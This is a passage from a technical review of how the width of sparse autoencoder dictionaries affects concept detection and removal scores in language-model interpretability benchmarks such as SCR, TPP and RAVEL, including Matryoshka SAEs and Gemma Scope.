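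Whether concept recall rises or falls in a wider dictionary can therefore depend on the mix of broad and specific concepts on the list. Suppose a narrow dictionary matches every broad concept on a list and none of the specific ones, and a wider dictionary loses a third of the broad concepts but gains half of the specific ones. If 60% of the list is broad, recall is 60% in both dictionaries. If the list is 80% broad, recall falls from 80% to 63%, and if it is 20% broad, recall rises from 20% to 53%. The 26 first letters are all broad concepts and the chemical elements are all specific ones, so recall can fall on the first list and rise on the second for the same pair of dictionaries.

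## Do interventions on matched latents show the same dependence on width?

A latent can detect a concept perfectly even if other latents also carry it. In biographies of women, one latent might fire on "she", another on "her" and a third on female first names. Any of them could pass a detection rule for gender, but deleting one leaves the other two in place. Removing the matched latents therefore tests whether the group carries the whole concept and little else, which correlation doesn't test. SAEBench calls these two properties completeness and isolation.

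Two of their tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), set latents to zero and measure the effect on a linear probe. The third, RAVEL, swaps latent values between two inputs and measures the effect on the language model's own answers. (TAPAScore works the other way round, since it changes the input and records which latents respond.)

### What zeroing a latent does to a probe

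An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly. In SCR and TPP, the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back after the intervention, so that only the chosen latents change. If $L$ is the set of zeroed latents and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, the activation $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

A probe with weight vector $p$ then loses $f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot p)$ from its score for each latent in $L$. Averaging over positive and negative examples gives the attribution score, which both tests use to choose latents:

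$$I_i = (d_i \cdot p)\left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{pos}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{neg}}\right).$$

Zeroing latents shrinks the gap between the probe's average scores for the two classes by exactly the sum of those latents' attribution scores.

This is another matching rule, and it treats absorption differently from the F1 rule. A latent that has absorbed part of a concept writes the concept's direction, so this rule counts it. But if the latent fires in only 1% of the positive texts, it ranks low, as it would if latents were being chosen for a sparse probe by mean difference. When a concept has many such latents, each contributes little, and a short list of top latents will miss most of them.

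### Professors, nurses and gender

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCR and TPP, and automated a method in which a person deletes latents that a classifier should not use. In the skewed sample of male professors and female nurses, gender and profession separate the two groups equally well, so the probe learns some mixture of both.

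They then test the probe on a balanced sample, in which half the biographies are of female professors or male nurses. On those, a probe that gets the profession right gets the gender wrong. Its accuracies for gender and for profession can therefore average at most 75%. These are the accuracies before removal and the best that any of their SAEs achieved after it:

| Language model | Latents removed | Gender, before | Gender, after | Profession, before | Profession, after |
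|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Gender | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Profession | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

In Pythia-70M, removing gender latents lowers the probe's gender accuracy almost to chance and makes the probe a good detector of profession. The Gemma 2 2B probe relies mostly on profession before any latents are removed, so removing profession latents is the more informative test for that model.

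The SCR score is this gain as a share of the largest possible gain. If a probe trained directly on profession reached 0.95 in Pythia-70M, an invented figure, the score would be

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{0.91 - 0.72}{0.95 - 0.72} \approx 0.83.$$

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that the experimenter does not retrain the biased probe after the removal. The score is 0 if the removal recovers none of the lost accuracy, and it can be negative if the supposed gender latents also carried information about profession. A low score can mean that the removal left much of the gender signal in place or that it also removed some of the profession signal.

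SAEBench averages SCR over four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories, where the unwanted signal is the sentiment of the review. It chooses latents by their attribution to a probe for the unwanted signal alone. The earlier paper also tried using a language model to discard latents that looked unrelated to the concept. Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so SAEBench leaves it out.

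### One class at a time

SCR needs two labels that can be made to correlate, while TPP needs only several classes, such as five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker). The TPP score is the average drop in accuracy of the targeted probes minus the average drop of the other probes.

Suppose that zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.65 and that of the other four probes from 0.95 to 0.93. The dentist concept then contributes 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 to the average. If one of the zeroed latents responded to office jobs in general, the other probes would lose more accuracy and the score would fall.

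Accuracy responds unevenly to partial removal. Imagine a probe whose average scores for the two classes lie four standard deviations apart, with its threshold halfway between them and equal numbers of positive and negative texts. If the zeroed latents fire only on positive texts and the noise stays the same, the results are:

| Share of the gap removed | Accuracy of the probe | Drop |
|---|---|---|
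| None | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| A quarter | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Half | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Now suppose that 20 latents share the concept equally in a narrow dictionary and 80 in a wide one, and that each alone identifies 90% of texts correctly. A one-latent probe scores 0.90 at both widths, but the removal score from zeroing 20 latents falls from 0.48 to 0.07, because those 20 carry the whole concept in the narrow dictionary and only a quarter of it in the wide one.

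### Moving Paris to Japan

In RAVEL's swap from Tokyo to Paris, the experimenter changes latent values only at the last token of "Paris". The language model then completes prompts such as "Paris is in the country of". The two halves of the score are cause, the rate at which the targeted attribute changes, and isolation, the rate at which the other attributes stay the same.

An intervention that changed nothing would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an overall score of 0.5. Copying everything about Tokyo would also score near 0.5. A supervised method that learns its own directions reaches 0.87, so most of the useful range lies between 0.5 and 0.87.

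SAEBench uses 500 entities, drawn from cities and Nobel laureates. An optimiser learns which latents to swap, and how many, from 7,000 examples. Half of these train it for cause (changing the target attribute) and half for isolation (leaving other attributes unchanged). The score is computed on 3,000 further examples. Splitting a concept into many latents therefore doesn't in itself prevent a successful intervention, because the optimiser can select all of them.

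SCR and TPP measure effects on a probe's output, so they need no further run of the language model, but they can show a large effect on a direction that the model itself ignores. In RAVEL, the later layers process the altered activation, so a change in the answer shows that the model uses the information in the swapped latents. However, a few strong latents may be enough to change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore chose zeroing for SCR and TPP, which removes a concept's influence only when all the latents that carry it are zeroed.

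### Removal gets harder as dictionaries widen

In the SAEBench suite on Gemma 2 2B, SCR with 20 zeroed latents falls for most architectures as the dictionary grows from 4k to 65k latents, but it usually rises for the Matryoshka SAE, whose training protects general latents. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, both SCR and TPP get worse between 16k and 1M latents at three layers each of the 2B and 9B models.

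Leask and colleagues ran TPP on their eight GPT-2 dictionaries, which range from 768 to 98,304 latents, zeroing up to 50 latents. On two datasets the score gradually falls with width, though not at every step. Their printed formula subtracts accuracies instead of drops in accuracy, so read literally, a lower score would be better. SAEBench's formula has the same reversed sign, but SAEBench still treats high scores as good, so the downward trend almost certainly means that removal becomes less effective. L0 stays between 35 and 44 across the eight dictionaries, so a change in sparsity is unlikely to be the cause.

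Chance is not a good explanation for the falling scores either. A wider dictionary has more latents that might happen to point along the probe, so chance should raise scores as width increases. In the original paper, an untrained ReLU SAE did fairly well on TPP when no judge screened the latents. Karvonen and colleagues think this was because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once. With that many active latents, ranking by attribution can find 50 that point along the probe by chance. A high TPP score is therefore weak evidence of learning.

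Better reconstruction should also help the wide dictionaries, because zeroing latents can't remove any part of a concept that the SAE leaves in its reconstruction error. Wider SAEs leave less of the concept in the error but still do worse, which suggests that the problem is how they distribute the concept among their latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting and absorption.

### Swapping does not follow the same pattern

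The natural-gradient-flow paper by Vafaii and colleagues reports RAVEL scores for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B over a similar range of widths. The first four columns of results are for dictionaries they trained, at the L0 where the two ordinary SAE designs scored best on RAVEL. The remaining columns are for Gemma Scope.

| Width | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Mean-field | BeFOND | Gemma Scope, L0 near 20 | Gemma Scope, L0 near 70 | Gemma Scope, highest L0 |
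|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.696 | 0.786 | 0.599 | 0.696 | 0.749 |
| 65k | 0.745 | 0.737 | 0.733 | 0.814 | 0.647 | 0.704 | 0.749 |
| 131k | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.816 | 0.641 | 0.708 | 0.749 |
| 524k | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.685 | 0.827 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.756 |
| 1M | – | – | – | – | 0.591 | 0.693 | 0.742 |

From 16k to 65k, SCR already falls for most designs, but RAVEL rises or stays level in every column. BeFOND keeps improving up to 524k, gaining 0.041 in total. Matryoshka gains 0.012, and its target L0 is 400 at every width, so a change in sparsity doesn't explain the gain. Mean-field ends slightly lower than it started, though its scores at 524k vary a lot between training runs.

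In the sparsest Gemma Scope SAEs, scores clearly rise and then fall as width increases. The rise comes almost entirely from cause, which goes from 0.51 at 16k to 0.61 at 65k while isolation stays at 0.69. By 1M, cause has fallen to 0.56 and isolation to 0.63. Each of these figures comes from a single SAE. One possible reason for the fall is that very wide, very sparse dictionaries hold latents for individual cities. If a single latent for Paris carried the country, language and continent together, the optimiser would have to swap all three or none. This explanation is a guess.

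RAVEL also handles the reconstruction error differently. SAEBench leaves the error out because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. This removes any information about Paris that the SAE missed, along with anything else in the error that the language model needed. Wider dictionaries reconstruct more of the activation, and this alone could raise their RAVEL scores even if they separated country from language no better.

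Two further results give reason to doubt that a steady RAVEL score means concepts have stayed intact. *C²R* (2026) adds a constraint to the training of BatchTopK SAEs that reduces both splitting and absorption but leaves the RAVEL score about the same. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries whose decoder directions were held close to their random starting points matched fully trained ones on RAVEL. RAVEL seems to respond weakly to the changes that make SCR and TPP fall.

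The concepts tested may matter too. SCR and TPP use gender, sentiment, professions and product categories, which many words can indicate. RAVEL uses attributes of named entities, read at one token. A wide dictionary is more likely to have gained suitable latents for these attributes.

### Is a fixed number of latents fair?

Twenty latents are 0.5% of a dictionary with 4k latents but only 0.03% of one with 65k. SCR may fall in wider dictionaries only because the experimenter changes a smaller fraction of their latents. Karvonen and colleagues chose 20 for SAEBench because a person could inspect that many. In their earlier paper, they had raised the number until the SAEs differed significantly, and they called the best choice an open problem.

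To answer the objection, they compare the 16k and 65k SAEs with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents zeroed. They report that designs without Matryoshka's nested structure still get worse with width across this range, so the decline does not depend on zeroing exactly 20 latents.

Each comparison zeroes the same number of latents at both widths, so the share zeroed is a quarter as large in the wider SAE. An equal-share test would compare zeroing 5 latents in the 16k SAE with zeroing 20 in the 65k SAE, or 20 with 80. Between 4k and 65k, it would compare 20 with 320. The budgets in SAEBench allow the comparison of 5 with 20, but the published argument doesn't include it.

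The share of the dictionary that is zeroed is a poor measure, because adding a thousand latents for chemical elements makes 20 latents a smaller share without making gender any harder to remove. The share matters only if the added latents carry some of the concept, and in that case the objection is the same as the splitting hypothesis. It is still unclear whether the wide dictionary has only divided the concept or has also mixed it with others. If SCR in the 65k SAE reached the 16k SAE's score once enough latents were zeroed, the concept would be divided but still separable. If it levelled off below that score, zeroing more latents would be damaging the wanted signal as well. The largest budget can't easily settle this, because the ranking of the architectures is stable from 5 to 50 latents but no longer holds at 500.

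SAEBench is also inconsistent about which designs improve with width. Its main text names Matryoshka as the only architecture that does so on such tests, and Karvonen and colleagues wrote on the project's website that SCR got worse for all the designs they had tested before Matryoshka. But the caption to their chart of SCR by budget lists both ReLU and Matryoshka as improving from 16k to 65k. ReLU has no nested structure, so the statement that designs without one still degrade is too broad. The weaker statement elsewhere in the text, that SCR falls for "most" architectures, is consistent with both designs improving. The caption adds that ReLU has the lowest SCR scores and Matryoshka the highest. Because ReLU removes little of the unwanted signal at 16k, its score has more room to rise than to fall, so the improvement doesn't show that wide ReLU dictionaries isolate concepts well.

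### Found, but in too many places

One-latent probing scores hardly change between 16k and 65k latents, while SCR falls for most designs. These results are compatible because detecting a concept takes only one good latent, but removing it requires finding nearly all the latents that carry it. Adding latents that repeat or subdivide the concept can make removal much harder without affecting detection.

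A fall in SCR is therefore not a reason to stop counting a concept as recalled. If anything, a concept that survives the removal of 20 latents is represented by more of the dictionary's latents. A concept that the SAE missed completely would also resist removal, because its information would lie in the reconstruction error. No latent would detect that concept, however, so a detection score is needed to distinguish the two cases.

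Whether the concept counts as recalled depends on what the match is for. Detecting when a text mentions a nurse takes only one reliable latent, so the wide dictionary still has the concept. Removing gender from a hiring classifier takes the complete group of latents, because a match that covers a quarter of the signal would leave most of the bias in place. For this second purpose, a dictionary could lose a concept as it widens even though every latent it uses for that concept is an excellent detector.

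The published scores do not show how often this happens. SCR averages over eight pairs of classes and TPP over ten classes, so the average could drop because every removal works slightly less well or because a few fail completely.

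## How much of the effect comes from sparsity, training budget and architecture?

Two published dictionaries of different widths usually differ in other ways too. The wider one may have fewer active latents, more training text or more dead latents, and it may come from another layer. Any of these factors can change a matching score. Even Gemma Scope, which includes a set of SAEs meant for studying width, holds only some of these factors constant.

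For that set, Lieberum and colleagues trained six widths, from $2^{14}$ (16k) to $2^{19}$ (524k) latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Every width uses the same sparsity coefficients. The SAEs with 1M latents use a different range of coefficients, so they aren't part of the set, though they often appear at the end of the same curve. Training used 4 billion tokens at 16k latents, 8 billion from 32k to 524k, and 16 billion at 1M. Only the five widths from 32k to 524k share both the coefficients and the amount of training text.

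### The same coefficient can give a different L0

The loss for these SAEs is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. The coefficient $\lambda$ works like a price, since activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. When a wide dictionary replaces separate latents for colour and shape with one for blue squares, the cost drops from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$, and L0 falls although the coefficient has not changed.

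In the probing results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the highest L0 available was 445 at width 16k and 227 at width 524k. These SAEs presumably share the smallest sparsity coefficient. If so, the average latent's firing rate fell 63-fold, from 2.7% of tokens to 0.04%, when width increased 32-fold at a fixed coefficient.

Lieberum and colleagues also plotted how often individual latents fire, using SAEs for the 9B model with an L0 of about 50. Most latents fire less often as the dictionary widens. At that L0, the average latent fires on one token in 330 at a width of 16k and one in 10,500 at 524k. But a cluster of latents still fires extremely often. These latents count toward L0, so two SAEs with the same L0 can differ in how many active latents per token are left to represent specific concepts.

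A change in L0 can alter a match even if the latent's direction stays the same. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of inputs. Before thresholding, a latent's value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones. Moving only the threshold gives these scores:

| Threshold | Share of inputs on which the latent fires | Precision | Activation recall | F1 |
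|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.0% | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 2.5 | 4.0% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 3.5 | 1.6% | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

At an F1 cut-off of 0.7, the concept counts as found only with the middle threshold.

The first-letter results follow the same pattern. In the 65k TopK SAEs, raising L0 from 40 to 160 roughly halves precision but triples activation recall, which recovers more than half of the F1 lost between 4k and 65k latents. The SAEs being compared were trained separately, so their latents may also differ in direction.

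The sparsity coefficient can also affect how much of the extra width an SAE uses. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on small parity puzzles, then trained SAEs with between half and 16 times as many latents as neurons. They counted "effective features" by taking the exponential of the entropy of the latents' shares of total activation, so ten equally active latents count as ten. With a coefficient of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary widened. At 0.01 it kept growing, which they attribute to splitting. This was a toy task without labelled concepts.

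### The same text is not the same amount of training

Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAEBench SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. With $T$ training tokens, the average latent fires

$$\frac{T \cdot L_0}{M}$$

times during training. At an L0 of 40, that is 4.9 million times in a 4k SAE and 305,000 times in a 65k SAE. Since a latent's decoder direction learns mainly from inputs on which the latent fires, equal text gives the average latent in the wider SAE a sixteenth as many examples. Equal computing power would widen the gap, because each training step costs more in a wider SAE.

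Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points during training. Many scores were close to their final values after 50 million tokens, though they kept improving slowly. At the same L0, the average latent in a finished 65k SAE has accumulated 2.5 times as many activations as the average latent in a 16k SAE after 50 million tokens. Undertraining is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference between the 16k and 65k SAEs. Rare latents may still need more text, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest larger training budgets for wide dictionaries.

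The case is weaker for the BeFOND comparison, in which every SAE was trained on only 50 million tokens. At the same L0, the average latent in a 524k-latent SAE fires 1/32 as often as one in a 16k-latent SAE trained on the same text. The nearly flat probing curves for BatchTopK and Matryoshka might have risen with more training.

Dead latents make the stated width misleading, as in the 34M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The number of dead latents depends partly on training. Karvonen and colleagues found that initializing the decoder as the transpose of the encoder was important for avoiding them. Two suites with the same stated width can therefore have different numbers of latents available for matching.

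The variance an SAE explains depends on the layer, even when width and L0 are fixed. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes a public release of SAEs with 32k latents each. At an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, the standard versions explain 92% of the variance at layer 0, 72% at layer 14 and 77% at layer 18. Plotting a narrow SAE from one layer and a wide SAE from another on the same curve would mix the effect of layer with the effect of width.

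### A test on heart recordings

In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) controlled several of these variables at once. The benchmark covers six neural networks trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Duan trained 450 BatchTopK SAEs on these networks, using five depths per network, five widths from 768 to 24,576 latents, and three random starts for each combination. Each SAE trained for 8,000 steps and averaged 96 active latents per recording.

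For each clinical measurement, such as heart rate, the matching rule picks the latent with the strongest correlation on 4,096 training recordings and tests that latent on new patients. A measurement counts as covered if the correlation, ignoring its sign, is at least 0.20. The table gives averages for the MIMIC-IV-ECG collection, where Duan used seven measurements. The numbers of live latents are calculated from the average share of dead latents.

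| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Variance explained | Mean correlation | Measurements covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 3% | 743 | 0.973 | 0.299 | 71% |
| 3,072 | 13% | 2,660 | 0.971 | 0.281 | 62% |
| 6,144 | 28% | 4,442 | 0.971 | 0.284 | 63% |
| 12,288 | 46% | 6,623 | 0.971 | 0.284 | 64% |
| 24,576 | 64% | 8,946 | 0.970 | 0.283 | 63% |

The stated width grows 32-fold, but the number of live latents grows only 12-fold. Coverage falls from the narrowest dictionary to the next and then hardly changes. Results vary more between layers than between widths. Averaged over widths, the mean correlation is 0.298 halfway through the networks and 0.252 at the end, and coverage ranges from 55% to 69% across the five depths.

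On the smaller PTB-XL collection, the variance explained on held-out recordings falls from 0.968 to 0.948 as the SAE gets wider and the share of dead latents rises from 2% to 60%. Width alone should not make reconstruction worse when the number of active latents is fixed, because a wide SAE could copy the narrow one and leave its other latents unused. PTB-XL has 15,149 training recordings, fewer than the number of latents in the widest SAE. With the same number of training steps, the decline almost disappears on MIMIC, which has 70,260 training recordings. This points to overfitting, which is also a likely cause of some declines on the CUB bird photographs.

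Matching by correlation with a continuous measurement favours latents that fire often. If the measurement is normally distributed and a latent switches on only for the highest values, the correlation can reach about 0.63 when the latent fires as often as the average live latent at the narrowest width, but only 0.28 at the widest. The best latents in the wide dictionaries must therefore fire more often than average. In a PTB-XL comparison at a width of 6,144, individual channels of the original networks had higher mean correlations than the best SAE latents in all six networks, possibly because the channels are not sparse. Correlation with a continuous measurement is therefore a poor test of whether a wide dictionary has gained specific concepts.

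Duan also matched sparsity another way, by keeping one sixty-fourth of the dictionary active, so that the number of active latents grows from 12 to 384 with width. Averaged over widths at the middle depth, this changed the correlation score by at most 0.014 and coverage by at most 0.027, though the changes at particular widths could be larger. The ranking of the six networks by coverage also changed, most of all at 12,288 latents, so even a comparison between networks can depend on how sparsity is matched.

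### How Matryoshka training protects general latents

Changing the training loss has a much larger effect on absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced an SAE that has to reconstruct each activation several times. Their main version has 65,536 latents. The encoder calculates all the activations once, and BatchTopK keeps the largest. The decoder then reconstructs the input from the first 2,048 latents alone, from the first 6,144, from the first 14,336, from the first 30,720, and finally from all of them. The loss adds up the five errors:

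$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of prefix sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term is an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs.

The earlier calculation for absorption shows why this helps. There, the child latent made up for a drop of $\delta$ in the parent latent's activation, so the sparsity penalty fell at no cost in reconstruction. Now suppose that $q$ of the prefixes contain the parent latent but not the child latent. In those prefixes nothing makes up for the missing activation, and each has a squared error of $1+\delta^2$ on such inputs. The part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

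$$q\,\delta^2 - \lambda\delta,$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/(2q)$, provided that this is below 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and one such prefix, the parent latent loses only 5% of its activation. BatchTopK has a limited number of places instead of a penalty, but the trade-off is similar, because switching off the parent saves a place and raises the error in every prefix that lacks the child.

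If parent and child join the dictionary in the same group, $q$ is zero and nothing prevents full absorption. The last group in the 65k version holds 34,816 latents, more than half the dictionary, so its more general latents are not protected from absorption by others in the group.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. An ordinary SAE switched off parent latents when their children were present, while the Matryoshka SAE kept them on. In a small language model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a complete latent for female words and separate ones for individual names.

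For Gemma 2 2B, they kept the data, its order and the training settings the same as for SAEBench's other designs. These are the results at 65k latents and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also did better than every other design on both concept removal tests, SCR and TPP. In one-latent probing, it beat BatchTopK at every L0 and had the best scores of all at low L0.

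As width increased from 4k to 16k to 65k latents, almost all scores for the Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved, while those for other designs often got worse. These scores are averages over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. The later SAEBench results broadly agree, apart from a slight rise in absorption.

Variations on the loss support the explanation. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the small prefixes less weight, absorption and SCR got worse, but the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations improved. Using three groups instead of five had a similar effect. With ten groups, absorption improved slightly, but reconstruction and description scores got worse. Making training depend more on small prefixes thus reduces absorption but worsens reconstruction.

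These results change how to interpret the width effect, because most of the absorption in a 65k dictionary comes from letting specific latents take over from general ones without a penalty, and a wider dictionary gives them more chances to do so. However, the published group sizes are fixed fractions of the dictionary. If the same fractions apply at every width, the first group has 128 latents in a 4k SAE and 2,048 in a 65k SAE. Widening the dictionary then also changes how many latents must reconstruct the input on their own, so the curve doesn't isolate width for this design either.

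### Costs and failures

Training a Matryoshka SAE with five prefixes takes about 50% longer. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than other designs above an L0 of 200, and that their SCR advantage on Gemma 2 2B does not appear on Pythia-160M. On the chess model, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage in coverage or board reconstruction, and slightly worse scores at high L0. They note that the model has only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is already a large fraction of its capacity.

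The small prefixes are also prone to hedging, the mixing of correlated features in one latent, because they contain fewer latents than the network has features. According to *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, hedging and absorption pull the encoder in opposite directions in toy models. The release therefore lets the errors of larger prefixes influence the latents in smaller ones to limit hedging, although this adds some pressure towards absorption. When Bussmann and colleagues blocked that influence, absorption improved at low L0 but probing and SCR got worse. An SAE can therefore have a low absorption score even when its general latents are less accurate.

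*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. So a Matryoshka SAE retrained at a new width can still lose a match by chance.

### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues dealt with the changing L0 directly. For Gemma Scope 2, they replaced the fixed price per active latent with a penalty for missing a target $L_0^\star$:

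$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2.$$

The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs also use Matryoshka training and a second penalty on latents that fire very often. At four layers of each Gemma 3 model, the residual-stream SAEs have widths of 16k, 64k, 256k and 1M, with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. Suites covering every layer have only 16k and 256k latents, with targets of 10 and 100. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a model card for part of the collection, gives the targets as ranges, such as 30 to 60 for "medium", and recommends 64k or 256k latents for general use. Because two SAEs with the same label can differ in L0 by a factor of two, a comparison should use the exact value stored with each SAE.

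This collection is better suited to studying width than the original, but the results would apply to SAEs with Matryoshka training. The two collections also use different language models and sparsity penalties, which would confound a comparison between them. The Gemma Scope curves for absorption, probing, SCR and RAVEL come from the original collection.

### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

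To isolate width, an experimenter would use the same language model, layer, training text and SAE design throughout, and match L0 on the texts used to test the concepts. Each width would need several training runs, a count of live latents and enough training for the scores to level off. The concepts, test examples and matching rule would also stay the same. No published curve meets all these conditions, but several meet most of them:

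| Dictionaries | L0 across widths | Training per SAE | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, 768 to 98k | 35 to 44 | 300 million tokens | one |
| SAEBench's TopK designs, 4k to 65k | same targets | same 500 million tokens | one |
| Gemma Scope at layer 12, 32k to 524k | close, if chosen to match | 8 billion tokens | one |
| ECG SAEs of Duan, 768 to 24,576 | 96 | 8,000 steps | three |

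The declines remain under these controls. First-letter F1 is lower in the wider of two SAEBench TopK SAEs with the same L0 and training text, and TPP falls with width in the GPT-2 SAEs. One-latent probing on Gemma Scope still gets worse between 32k and 524k latents, though the size of the effect again depends on sparsity, with a change of 0.025 at an L0 near 20 and 0.009 at an L0 near 70.

A single Matryoshka SAE is another possible control, because its prefixes are dictionaries of different widths, and each wider prefix contains all the latents of the narrower ones. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 36,864 latents and compared its five prefixes, the smallest with 2,304 latents, with separate BatchTopK SAEs of the same widths and L0 values. They measured reconstruction and how much the latents' directions overlap, but did not test labelled concepts. After training, one fixed threshold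 decides which latents fire, so adding a later group cannot switch off an earlier latent or lower a concept's best single-latent F1. Scoring the prefixes on a concept list would therefore measure what the added latents contribute, without the losses that retraining can cause.
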